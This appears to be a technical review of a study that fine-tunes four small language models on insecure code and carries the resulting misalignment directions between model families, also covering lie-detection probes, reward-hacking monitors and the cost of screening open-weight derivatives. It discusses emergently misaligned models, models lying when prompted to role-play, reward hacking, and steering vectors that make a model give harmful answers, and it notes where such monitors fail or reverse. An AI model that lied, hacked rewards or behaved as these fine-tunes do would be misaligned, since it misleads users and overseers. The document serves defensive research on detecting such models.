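Syed gives models from four families the same insecure-code training and transfers the resulting directions between families. Most other work on transfer between families uses models not fine-tuned to misbehave, and most other studies of misaligned fine-tunes compare directions within one family.

Syed concludes that a carried direction can screen another family's models but can't correct them. The steering results support the claim about correction, but whether it can screen them is still open because Syed never tested a carried direction on a harmless fine-tune.

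### Four models with the same training

Syed fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B on the roughly 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley and colleagues. He trained each model for one pass through the data with a rank-16 LoRA adapter. Training differed only for Gemma, whose examples were limited to 512 tokens instead of 1,024 to save memory.

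The test set has 115 prompts. Eight are questions from Betley and colleagues, 62 concern power-seeking, deception, manipulation or sycophancy, and the other 45 are harmless questions, reasoning problems and coding prompts. The outcome measure is "code spillover", the number of answers that contain code, code-like syntax or references to insecure programming. A pattern-matching program counts these answers, and its results matched human labels on all 60 answers that Syed checked.

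For each model, Syed computed a shift direction at the last layer, using the last token of each prompt. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activation at that token reduced code spillover in all four models. The table gives the number of answers with code, out of 115. The last column shows the best result from the three steering strengths Syed tried.

| Model | Base model | Fine-tuned, first run | Fine-tuned, second run | Second run, own direction subtracted |
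|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4 | 76 | 70 | 32 |
| Gemma | 4 | 43 | 49 | 28 |
| Llama | 4 | 72 | 83 | 32 |
| Ministral | 4 | 50 | 55 | 17 |

The two runs without steering differ by 5 to 11 answers, a rough indication of the noise. The reductions of 21 to 51 answers are much larger. On 12 further prompts not used to compute the directions, steering cut the number of answers with code from 9 to 3 in Qwen, 7 to 1 in Llama, 5 to 1 in Gemma and 3 to 0 in Ministral.

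Syed compared each direction with three controls of equal length: a random direction, a direction perpendicular to the real one, and a real direction from the wrong layer or wrong source model. An effect counted as specific if every control produced less than half of the real direction's reduction. Qwen, Llama and Ministral passed with their own directions, and random and perpendicular directions changed the count by at most two answers. Gemma was borderline because one of the four random directions tested produced at least half of the real direction's reduction.

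### Carrying the directions

Syed then fitted a ridge map for each of the 12 ordered pairs of models and multiplied the source's shift direction by it to carry the direction into the target. He tested whether the carried direction's scores separated the fine-tuned target's activations from its base model's on the same prompts, and whether subtracting the carried direction reduced code spillover. The table groups the results by target.

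| Source → target | Accuracy (95% interval) | Answers with code, before → after steering | Controls that did at least half as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma → Qwen | 77% (64 to 85) | 70 → 27 | Random, wrong layer or source |
| Llama → Qwen | 75% (68 to 81) | 70 → 70 | |
| Ministral → Qwen | 85% (67 to 87) | 72 → 71 | |
| Gemma → Llama | 87% (75 to 93) | 79 → 56 | All three |
| Qwen → Llama | 77% (67 to 83) | 79 → 33 | All three |
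| Ministral → Llama | 92% (74 to 93) | 82 → 69 | All three |
| Gemma → Ministral | 90% (84 to 93) | 55 → 35 | All three |
| Qwen → Ministral | 72% (65 to 80) | 55 → 30 | Random, right-angled |
| Llama → Ministral | 80% (69 to 84) | 55 → 55 | |
| Llama → Gemma | 93% (8 to 97) | 49 → 49 | |
| Ministral → Gemma | 90% (20 to 97) | 50 → 50 | |
| Qwen → Gemma | 23% (4 to 97) | 49 → 49 | |

Six of the 12 carried directions reduced code spillover, by 13 to 46 answers. The smallest reduction came from the direction carried from Ministral to Llama, and it was barely larger than the difference between two unsteered runs of Llama. A direction's accuracy poorly predicted its steering effect. The direction carried from Ministral to Qwen had an accuracy of 85% but changed only one answer, while the one carried from Qwen to Ministral had an accuracy of 72% and removed code from 25 answers.

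None of the six effective directions was specific, since a random direction of the same length was at least half as effective in every case. Syed therefore describes transferred directions as generally disrupting the target model, with unpredictable effects on its other abilities.

### Why random directions worked

In the Llama controls, a random direction as long as the model's own shift direction changed at most two answers, while one as long as the direction carried from Qwen removed code from at least 23. Both were applied at the same layer, so their difference in length most likely explains the gap. The same contrast appears in Qwen and Ministral. The carried vectors that had an effect were therefore probably much longer than the target models' own shift directions, and a long enough vector in any direction stops these models from writing code.

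The location of the edit makes this more plausible. Syed edits the activation at the final prompt token, after the last layer. No later layer uses that activation, and later tokens can't attend to it. If the code works as the paper describes, steering can directly change only the first token of the answer, and it affects the rest only through that token. A fine-tuned model that was about to start its answer with code might start with an ordinary word instead and then continue in prose. A large enough random change to the activation could have the same effect.

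This would also explain why adding the directions to the base models had so little effect. Code spillover rose from 4 to 14 answers in Qwen and stayed at 4 in the other three. At full strength, the added vector moves the base model's average activation exactly to the fine-tuned model's average. But the base model still generates every token after the first with its own weights, which have no tendency to produce code answers.

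Syed finds that some models act as donors and others as receivers. Gemma's direction worked in all three other models, Llama's worked in none, and no other model's direction worked in Gemma. Differences in vector length could produce this pattern even if the directions represent the same thing. The three vectors from Llama left the targets' counts exactly unchanged, as very short vectors would. The reported counts would also be unchanged if every steering strength made the spillover worse and Syed reported the unsteered count as the best. A fairer test would give every transferred vector the same length as the target's own shift direction.

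### What the accuracies measure

Syed bases the case for cross-family screening on the accuracies, which look more encouraging than the steering results. Several features of the test make these accuracies hard to interpret. The points below are inferences from the paper's formulas and numbers.

The maps rest on very little data. Let $X_s$ hold the source's activations, with one row per prompt, and $X_t$ the target's. Syed fits $X_t\approx X_sW$ with a ridge penalty $\lambda=1$, and the solution can be written as

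$$W=X_s^\top\,(X_sX_s^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}X_t.$$

With 115 prompts, $X_s$ has 115 rows, so the rank of $W$ is at most 115. The map's outputs span at most 115 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and it erases any part of a source direction that is orthogonal to all 115 source activations. A carried direction is a weighted sum of the target's activations on these prompts. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts for each map.

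The formula also has no offset, so unless Syed centred the activations first, the map has to reproduce their average as well as their differences. The average is probably large here, because the last prompt token is normally the same template token in every prompt. In the extreme case where all prompts give the same activation, $\mu_s$ in the source and $\mu_t$ in the target, a source direction $v$ becomes approximately

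$$vW\approx\frac{v\cdot\mu_s}{\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2}\,\mu_t.$$

Every direction, even a random one, then maps to the same line, and $v$ determines only the sign and length of the result. Real prompts differ, so a real map preserves more information about $v$, but an uncentred fit still adds a component along $\mu_t$ to most of the directions it maps. A probe with that component partly measures whether fine-tuning strengthened or weakened the target's average activation, and harmless fine-tuning can do either.

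Syed also uses the forward rule to carry the probes. This mistake did the most damage in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments when the target was Gemma, which is also the target where Syed's accuracies are unstable. The intervals for the three directions carried into Gemma run from 20% or less up to 97%. An accuracy of 4% means that the direction separates the two groups almost perfectly but the wrong way round. So the carried directions could often distinguish the fine-tuned Gemma from its base, but which of the two scored higher depended on the choice of prompts.

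The reported effect sizes don't fit the accuracies. Syed gives an effect size of 222.9 for Gemma → Llama and describes it as Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two group means in standard deviations. For groups of equal size, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of scores on the wrong side of the midpoint to $4/d^2$, whatever the distribution. That limit is 0.008% for $d=222.9$, but an accuracy of 87% means 13% of scores were on the wrong side of the threshold used. Either this threshold was far from the midpoint or the effect sizes are in the raw units of the scores.

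If the effect sizes are in raw units, that would explain why Gemma's own direction has an effect size of 614.4 and Llama's has one of 18.6. In other versions of these models, Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance per activation entry of about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. Gemma's reputation as a strong source may therefore come partly from its larger activation values.

### Testing on the same prompts

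Within each model, the shift direction separated fine-tuned from base activations with an accuracy of 99.6%. Syed computed and tested each direction on the same 115 prompts, which can make a direction look better than it is. Suppose two groups of 115 activations were independent noise, spread equally over the 1,536 dimensions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The difference between their means would still separate them with an accuracy of about

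$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{2\times1536}{115}}\right)\approx 99.5\%.$$

The real result is unlikely to be pure noise. Both groups come from the same prompts, so most of the variation between prompts cancels in the shift direction, and real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions. But accuracy could be lower on new prompts, and the 12 held-out prompts were used only to test steering.

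Syed fitted the maps that carried the directions on "aligned activations", which could mean matched pairs or activations from the aligned base models. If the fitting data also included activations from the fine-tuned models, the maps could have learned the target's shift directly, and a company would need a misaligned target model to use the method. The accuracies of 72 to 93% suggest that this didn't happen, because such maps should have scored closer to 99.6%.

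### One fine-tune per family

Screening models requires telling harmful derivatives of a base model from harmless ones, and even accurate scores on new prompts would not show that the directions can do this.

An accuracy of 72% corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations between the two models' average scores. Over 115 prompts, that gap is about nine standard errors, so a company could detect even a much smaller shift. Syed's experiment doesn't show how far harmless fine-tuning would move a model along the same direction.

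In evaluating such a screen, each fine-tuned model counts as one observation, however many prompts it answers. Syed's intervals describe variation between prompts, so they would be just as narrow if a second insecure-code fine-tune of Llama behaved quite differently from the first. The paper suggests that its results bound the rate at which the screen would miss similar fine-tunes, but with four harmful models the bound is loose. Even if a screen caught all four, the true miss rate could be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. The paper does not estimate how many harmless derivatives a transferred direction would flag.

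All four fine-tunes also used insecure code as training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that insecure-code directions had little in common with directions from harmful advice, even in the same base model, so these results may not hold for other kinds of harmful data.

### A control with an effect of exactly zero

Syed trained one harmless Qwen model, using the same settings but secure code. Its shift direction had an accuracy of 50.0% and an effect size of 0.0, compared with 99.6% and 95.5 for the model trained on insecure code. Syed takes this as proof that the direction reflects the content of the training data.

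The result is too clean to be reassuring. Along a shift direction $v$, the two models' average scores differ by

$$v\cdot\mu_{\text{fine-tuned}}-v\cdot\mu_{\text{base}}=v\cdot v=\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

This is zero only if $v$ is zero, which means that fine-tuning left the average activation unchanged. Training on thousands of examples is very unlikely to do that. However, $v$ would be zero if the adapter never loaded or its weights never changed, because one of LoRA's two matrices normally starts at zero, so an untrained adapter adds nothing to the base model. Every score would then be zero, and a threshold would put all the activations on one side, giving an accuracy of exactly 50%.

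Syed might instead have scored the secure-code model along the insecure-code direction. An effect near zero would then be possible, but Drake and Eberstadt's measurements suggest it would be surprising. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same two datasets and compared each model's shift with two nearly perpendicular directions, one from the pretrained model to the instruction-tuned model and the other a contrast direction for misalignment.

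The insecure-code and secure-code shifts both had a cosine of about −0.75 to −0.80 with the first direction, so both kinds of code moved the model a long way back towards its pretrained state. Only insecure code moved it towards misalignment, with a cosine of 0.11 between its shift and the misalignment direction. By squared length, 56 to 64% of the insecure-code shift lay along the first direction, and about 1% lay along the misalignment direction. If the remaining parts of the two shifts are unrelated, the cosine between the full shifts is about 0.6, and a probe made from the insecure-code shift would also give a secure-code derivative a high score.

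These figures come from a much larger model, and Drake and Eberstadt used a plain prompt format without chat tokens, which may affect how far the model seems to move back. The figures still show why a harmless control matters. In that model, a shift direction would mainly detect fine-tuning on code, while a contrast direction would leave out most of the common shift.

### Code is not the same as misalignment

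Syed's outcome measure, code spillover, has a similar problem. It counts a harmless Python function given in answer to a cooking question, but not plain-English advice to poison someone. The fine-tuned Qwen put code in 42 of its 47 answers about power-seeking, deception and manipulation, but also in 15 of 30 answers to harmless questions and reasoning problems. For Llama, the figures were 38 of 47 and 17 of 30. The higher rates on sensitive topics might be related to misalignment, but they might equally come from how the prompts are worded.

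Drake and Eberstadt measured code and misalignment separately in Qwen2.5-32B models trained on insecure code with LoRA adapters of increasing rank. From rank 1 to rank 64, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, while the share of answers in prose fell from about 80% to 12% as the models answered more often in code. By Syed's measure, the rank-64 model would look the worst of the series. Models fine-tuned on secure code also tended to answer in code.

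The small models in Syed's study may have been barely misaligned. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, training on insecure code led to at most about 2% misaligned answers at any rank. Syed's models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters, and Syed reports no ratings of how harmful their answers were. The directions are therefore better described as directions for insecure-code training than for emergent misalignment. Repeating the experiment with harmful advice would avoid much of the problem, partly because advice datasets don't teach a model to answer in code.

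### Monitors for harmful text

No one appears to have published a replication of Syed's experiment or a version with larger models. The nearest studies transfer detectors for harmful text or for lies between models. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and transferred them to Mistral-7B without labelled examples from Mistral. They first reduced Qwen's activations to the directions that at least one probe uses, then fitted the map between the models with unlabelled texts.

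The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes. The last column is a control in which the target network has random weights.

| Probe | In Qwen2.5-7B | Carried to Mistral-7B | Carried to a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Content moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

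Because the random network has learned nothing, its result shows how well a probe can do from the words alone. This accounts for almost half of the carried probe's above-chance AUROC for harmful content and almost none for sentiment. Syed's detection test has no comparable control, so it is unclear how well a random direction would have distinguished the fine-tuned targets from their base models.

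Lee and Kondor also found that reducing the activations can discard useful information. They left a probe for privacy violations out of the set that defined the reduced space. In Mistral, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.929 with a map between full activations and 0.677 with a map between reduced ones. They present the drop as an advantage, because the reduced map carries little that the original probes don't cover, and users can see from the lower score that they shouldn't rely on it there. But a company that wanted to transfer a misalignment probe this way would have to include it in the set that defines the reduced space.

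Transferred probes can also reduce harmful behaviour without steering. Lee and Kondor had the target model write eight answers to each prompt and used the probes to choose one. The share of harmful prompts that got a substantive answer fell from 73.8% to 58.4% in Mistral and from 39.5% to 19.8% in Qwen2.5-3B. The chosen answer was a refusal for 5% of harmless prompts in Mistral and 6% in Qwen2.5-3B. Because this method doesn't change the activations, it avoids the disruption that made Syed's steering results hard to interpret.

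### Probes for lies

Nyoma (2026, *Rift*) transferred a lie detector between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once after an instruction to play a role and lie. Nyoma trained each probe on one model's anchor coordinates, computed from 48 neutral prompts, and tested it on the other two models. The AUROCs ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 and averaged 0.933. When the other models played a bluffing game instead of the role-play, the average fell to 0.821.

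The instructions to lie were longer than the honest prompts, so the probe could have been measuring length. Padding the honest prompts to the same length left the AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 at 0.87 to 0.90. But from Qwen to Phi-3, it dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked almost every honest answer above the lies. Nyoma can't tell whether length caused the original result or the padding disturbed Phi-3. As with the directions carried into Gemma, the signal transferred, but its sign depended on details of the test.

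Nyoma's steering experiment within Qwen shows that disrupting a model can easily be mistaken for controlling it. Adding the lie direction to honest answers seemed to work on all eight test facts when success only required the correct word to disappear. But the steered answers were incoherent, such as "Snowfall" in place of "Everest", and none of the eight succeeded when a plausible false answer was required. A fall in code spillover also measures only that something has disappeared, so it can't distinguish a corrected model from a disrupted one.

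In most of these tests, the honest and dishonest cases differ in their text, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) includes a stricter comparison between lies and honest denials with identical wording. It computes a new direction in each model, so it tests whether the method for finding a direction transfers, not whether the direction itself does. With the wording fixed, the direction separated lies from honest answers in Llama and Mistral and narrowly in Qwen, but failed on 34 lies in Gemma. Across all of each model's datasets, its average score was 0.775 in Mistral, 0.546 in Qwen and 0.515 in Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. On two of the Gemma datasets it scored below 0.3, so the direction was reversed. Since a direction can reverse even within the model it was computed in, a reversal after transfer isn't necessarily caused by the map between models.

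*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) comes closer to screening because it compares derivatives with different amounts of bad training data. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a training objective instead of doing the intended task. The researchers fine-tuned Falcon, Llama and Qwen models on data with varying shares of this behaviour and tested their monitors on held-out adapters. As the share of bad data increased, the signal grew differently in each family. A threshold that marks a Qwen derivative as heavily contaminated could therefore correspond to a different level of contamination in a Llama derivative, even if the direction itself transferred perfectly.

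## Screening with a carried direction, or computing a new one for each base model

A company that has a misalignment direction for a Qwen model and receives a Llama derivative can carry the Qwen direction over or compute a new one in Llama. Computing a new one requires making a misaligned Llama first. Carrying the direction over avoids that step, but it saves little work if the company also wants to know how many misaligned models its screen misses, because measuring that requires misaligned Llamas too.

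| Step | Carried direction | New direction |
|---|---|---|
| Get a direction | Run the same texts through both base models, pair the activations and fit a map | Fine-tune the target on harmful data and compare activations |
| Score a derivative | Run standard prompts through the derivative and its base model | The same |
| Set a threshold | Score harmless derivatives of the target | The same |
| Measure misses | Score misaligned derivatives of the target | The same, using models that played no part in computing the direction |

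Measuring how often a carried direction misses misaligned Llama derivatives requires examples of such models, and one example is enough to compute a new direction for Llama. Syed suggests that a direction from one misaligned model could screen other families without a misaligned reference model in each, but the clean and misaligned examples used to set thresholds in his auditing scenario would also have to be Llama models.

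The company could instead assume that the miss rate it measured in Qwen also holds in Llama. That is risky because some directions carried into Gemma separated the fine-tuned model from its base the wrong way round.

A carried direction might still be useful alongside a new one if averaging over several model families cancels some of the effects specific to one fine-tune's data. Kim and Han found that averaged directions worked well for refusal, but they did not test misalignment.

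### Setting a threshold on the target

Raw scores are not comparable across families because activations are much larger in some models than in others. Suppose harmless Llama derivatives score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and harmless Gemma derivatives score 200 with a standard deviation of 80. A threshold of 4 would be sensible for Llama but would flag nearly every Gemma derivative.

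Rescaling by the harmless derivatives fixes this. Let $S_m$ be the average score of derivative $m$ minus its base model's score on the same prompts. Then

$$z_m=\frac{S_m-\bar S_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

puts both families on one scale. A Llama derivative with a score of 5 and a Gemma derivative with a score of 440 both get $z=3$. Rescaling can't correct a reversed sign, and it doesn't guarantee that a $z$ of 3 is equally suspicious in both families.

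The number of harmless derivatives determines how well the company knows its false-alarm rate. A simple rule is to flag any derivative that scores above the highest of $n$ harmless ones. The chance that this rule's false-alarm rate exceeds $p$ is $(1-p)^n$. With 59 harmless derivatives, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the company needs 299.

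For popular base models, the company can download 59 fine-tunes. A few could be misaligned without anyone knowing, but if one model in 1,000 is misaligned, a sample of 59 has a 94% chance of containing none. The sample should resemble the models to be screened and include harmless fine-tunes on the same subjects as the harmful data, such as secure code and sound medical advice. Without these, the screen may flag every coding model.

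Misses are harder to measure because misaligned derivatives are rare, so the company will probably have to train them. If the screen catches all 29 misaligned derivatives in a test, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of similar models. The 29 should be trained on varied harmful data, because 29 copies trained on the same insecure code with different random seeds would reveal little about whether the screen catches models trained on bad medical advice.

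### Recipes that use only the target

There are several ways to compute a direction within one base model, and they differ in how much training and labelling they need.

The most direct way to compute a new direction is to fine-tune the base model on harmful data, collect the fine-tuned model's answers, have a judge model sort them into misaligned and aligned, and take the contrast direction between the two groups. Much of the evidence on steering and ablation within one base model comes from directions computed this way. Their record as detectors is mixed, as Li and colleagues' test with random tokens showed.

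*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also tests a replacement direction, fitted on the base model's activations for 822 prompts to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers will be. The table compares the two directions when the prompts are changed by adding random tokens or by paraphrasing. Each entry is a rank correlation with the resulting change in harmfulness.

| Fine-tuned model | Tokens added, contrast direction | Tokens added, fitted direction | Paraphrased, contrast direction | Paraphrased, fitted direction |
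|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | −0.06 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The fitted direction did better in all six comparisons, by the largest margin in Gemma. But it predicts which prompts elicit harmful responses from a model already known to be misaligned. Screening is a different task, so a company would have to test separately whether the direction helps with it.

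A second recipe uses the shift direction, which needs a misaligned fine-tune but no judged answers. Syed computed it from the last token of 115 prompts. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao and colleagues computed it from the 6,000 user requests in the insecure-code dataset. They removed the answers, added a fixed system message, and ran the requests through the base model and its fine-tune. They then averaged the difference in activations over all the tokens of each request, and then over the requests. They did this for six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

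Cao and colleagues tested these directions by steering. Adding three times the shift to an unmodified Qwen3.5-27B made it give coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of harmful request they tried. Overall, it gave more of these answers than the fine-tuned model did, and they contained less unrequested code. So a shift direction from insecure code seems to contain something related to harm as well as the habit of writing code. This evidence is limited because the benchmarks measure compliance with harmful requests, and the paper cites 2025 work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors also weakened refusals. Steering also doesn't show that the direction separates harmful derivatives from harmless ones.

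The third recipe, which Runjin Chen and four co-authors introduced in 2025 as "persona vectors", needs no training. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method compares a model's activations after a system prompt to be evil with its activations after a system prompt to be kind. Chen's team reported that narrow fine-tuning moves models along such vectors, and a screen would depend on that movement. Nadaf's role-play directions come from a similar contrast, but removing them eliminated only about a third of the misalignment in a fine-tuned Qwen.

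Under an evil prompt, the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training data varied widely between models. It was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, but +0.69 in Gemma. Because the average correlation was close to zero, Li and colleagues concluded that a prompted persona differs from a misaligned fine-tune. Given the variation between models, though, a persona vector may be a reasonable substitute for a fine-tuned direction in some base models and a poor one in others.

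A company can also reuse labelled text instead of a vector. It can run a Qwen fine-tune's misaligned and aligned answers through an unmodified Llama and compute the contrast direction there. This requires no map, training or judging of new answers. The weakness, as with the text probes carried between families, is that an aligned Llama may recognise harmful text just as well as a misaligned one.

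Syed also proposes a check that needs no reference model. The company computes the submitted derivative's own shift direction, subtracts it while the model runs, and sees whether the unwanted behaviour falls. If it does, and subtracting random directions of the same length doesn't have this effect, Syed concludes that the misalignment is concentrated along one direction and that steering may correct it. But the check starts from behaviour already observed, so it is better for diagnosing a known problem than for finding a new one. The result of the random control can also depend on chance, as it did for Gemma.

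Syed recommends evaluating fine-tunes with directions computed within the same model, but he used only one misaligned fine-tune per family, so his results don't provide a miss rate or false-alarm rate for unseen models. Computing a new direction is better than carrying one over mainly because it avoids errors from mapping the direction between models.

### What a new direction costs

Training a misaligned 14-billion-parameter model takes surprisingly little computation. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. For 7,000 examples of 300 tokens, seen once, that gives

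$$6\times(14\times10^9)\times(7{,}000\times300)\approx1.8\times10^{17}$$

operations. LoRA needs nearer four operations than six, because it computes no gradients for the frozen weights.

The estimates below assume an accelerator that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, writes 2,000 tokens per second when generating many answers at once, and rents for 3 dollars an hour. They also assume a judge model that costs 2 dollars per million tokens and scores each answer twice, once for harm and once for coherence, using 600 tokens each time. These prices and speeds are round numbers chosen for illustration.

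| Step | Amount of work | Accelerator time | Judging cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model | 7,000 examples of 300 tokens | 7 minutes | |
| Generate and judge answers | 4,000 answers of 300 tokens | 10 minutes | 10 dollars |
| Record activations at every layer | 4,000 prompts with answers, 400 tokens each | 2 minutes | |
| Check by steering at 10 layers | 2,000 answers of 300 tokens | 5 minutes | 5 dollars |
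| Total | | 24 minutes | 15 dollars |

The total comes to about 16 dollars, including rent. If 20% of the answers are misaligned, the company gets 800 misaligned examples. If only 2% are, as can happen when the training data is insecure code, it gets 80 and should use different training data or generate more answers.

Searching for the best layer to read from adds almost no compute, since one pass through the model produces the activations for every layer. Storing one average activation per answer at each of the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B takes about 2 gigabytes. Searching for the best layer to steer takes more compute because the model must generate new answers for each candidate layer, but a company that only wants to screen can skip this search. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, steering generally worked best at middle to late layers, which narrows the search.

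Staff time costs far more than computation. If an engineer needs two days to prepare the data, run the training and check the results, at 100 dollars an hour, staff time costs 1,600 dollars, about 100 times as much as the computation and judging. Much of this is a one-off cost because the engineer can reuse the scripts for the next base model.

Carrying a direction would save most of the 16 dollars. Fitting a map on 12,800 short texts, as Sadeghi and Becker did, takes about half a minute of accelerator time per model of this size. But an engineer still has to pair the tokens, choose layers and check the map, so the saving in staff time is uncertain. The anchor method needs only 300 unlabelled prompts, which reduces the preparation further.

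Testing the screen costs more than computing the direction. Training 29 misaligned and 59 harmless derivatives takes about 11 hours on one accelerator, and checking each with 400 judged answers brings the total to roughly 120 dollars. Downloading harmless derivatives instead of training them would lower that total. A carried direction needs the same tests as a new one, so a company that tests properly saves little by carrying a direction over from another base model.

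### Very large models and other cases for carrying

The calculation changes for very large models, mainly because of memory. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). Training it on the same 7,000 examples would therefore take only about 2.6 times as many operations as training the 14-billion-parameter model. But at two bytes per parameter, its weights alone fill 1.3 terabytes, or 17 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. A 405-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token would need 29 times the operations of the 14-billion-parameter model. That is still a modest amount of computation, about three and a half accelerator-hours, but the weights fill at least 11 accelerators.

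Syed saved memory by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each during training, which would reduce DeepSeek-R1's weights to about 340 gigabytes. Training across several accelerators still takes specialised software and people who know how to use it, and staff time would probably grow much faster than the cost of computation.

Carrying a direction avoids training the target model but still requires running it, because fitting a map requires the target's activations. Carrying helps most when a team can run a very large model and record its activations but lacks the equipment or skill to train it, when a contract forbids fine-tuning, or when a developer is unwilling to create a misaligned copy of a highly capable model. Even in these cases, persona vectors and borrowed text are alternatives that also require no training on the target. Carrying would be the better choice if the target refuses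 to play an evil character, or if the team has reason to think that fine-tuning causes changes that role-play doesn't reveal.

Without misaligned derivatives of the target model, the company can't measure how often the screen misses one, so it shouldn't clear a derivative just because it scores low. It can still use the scores to decide which derivatives to test first.

### How many base models matter

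Computing a new direction for each base model is more practical because most fine-tuned models derive from a small share of base models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) reports that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of the fine-tuned models counted on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

They give no figure for 90%, but their data allow a rough estimate. If the number of fine-tunes per base model falls with the model's rank as a power law, an exponent of about 1.3 fits the 80% figure, and reaching 90% would take about 240 base models. Going from 80% to 90% would mean adding almost 190 base models with few fine-tunes each.

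Both numbers are uncertain guides to language models today. The count includes speech and image models, which a language-model screen can ignore. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct derivatives of any model on the site. On the other hand, Bhandari and colleagues left out GPT-2 and BERT, and developers have released many new base models since February 2025.

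Counting model families understates how many directions or maps screening needs. In March 2024, the 15 most popular families accounted for 85.8% of 52,227 language-model releases, according to *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024). Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell to 11% from a peak of 44%. But one direction can't cover all the Qwen derivatives, because the Qwen3 release alone has 66 models, and each size needs its own direction or a map.

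The total number of derivatives depends on what people count. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is above 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). Part of the gap may come from definitions. In mid-2025, Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* listed over 113,000 models that use Qwen as a base, but over 200,000 that carry a Qwen tag. Many derivatives are compressed copies. Lambert and Brand exclude copies repackaged for personal computers and models with five or fewer downloads.

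To pick the right direction, the company has to know which base model a derivative came from. Laufer and colleagues traced a family tree for one of IBM's Granite models that has 147 members over five generations. A fine-tune of a fine-tune should still largely keep the original model's axes, so the company can start with the direction for the root of the tree. But Laufer and colleagues could trace only relationships that developers had recorded. Some derivatives have no record, and for those the company can compare the derivative's embedding table with those of known base models. For merged models, which combine the weights of two or more parents, the direction from any one parent may not work well.

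One direction per base model is also too few, because directions from insecure code and from harmful advice can be nearly perpendicular. With two directions per base model, covering 80% of derivatives would take about 100 directions, and covering 90% would take about 480. At 16 dollars per direction, computing the larger set would cost under 8,000 dollars. If each additional base model takes two hours of staff time, 240 additional models would add 48,000 dollars. The computing estimate is probably too high, since most popular models have fewer than 14 billion parameters. Lambert and Brand attribute about 75% of downloads to models with fewer than 10 billion.

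A large company or a government institute can afford these sums, so they have little reason, on cost alone, to rely on carried directions for popular base models. For the thousands of base models with only a few derivatives each, testing the derivatives' behaviour directly is probably cheaper than carrying a direction or computing a new one.

### Ten misaligned models among ten thousand

Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when misalignment is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 derivatives are misaligned, and a screen catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 500 harmless models, so only about 2% of the flagged models are misaligned.

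The next table uses more realistic detection rates, taken from the truthfulness probes described earlier. In this table, the new direction separates the classes as well as Qwen's own probe did, and the carried direction separates them as well as the probe carried from Llama did. Nobody has shown that misalignment directions perform this well, so the table is only an illustration.

| Direction | False-alarm rate | Misaligned models caught, on average | Harmless models flagged | Share of flagged models that are misaligned |
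|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 5% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Carried | 5% | 5 | 500 | 1.0% |
| New | 1% | 5.6 | 100 | 5.3% |
| Carried | 1% | 2.4 | 100 | 2.3% |

A company therefore can't reject a derivative based on its score alone. It has to test how the flagged models behave, for example by generating 400 answers from each and having a judge model rate them. Under the earlier assumptions, this costs about 1 dollar per model, or 500 dollars for the models flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 10,000 dollars for testing every derivative. New derivatives also keep adding to the workload. Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, reported 180 to 210 a day for Qwen in the first seven months of 2026, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 10 false alarms a day from Qwen alone.

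For this purpose, a carried direction could be useful even though it is less accurate. If the company can test only 500 of the 10,000 derivatives, choosing them at random would find an average of 0.5 misaligned models. Choosing the 500 with the highest scores would find about five with the carried direction and eight with the new one. But if the carried direction had the wrong sign, the misaligned models would be near the bottom of the ranking, and the company could find none in its tests and wrongly conclude that the collection contained no misaligned models.
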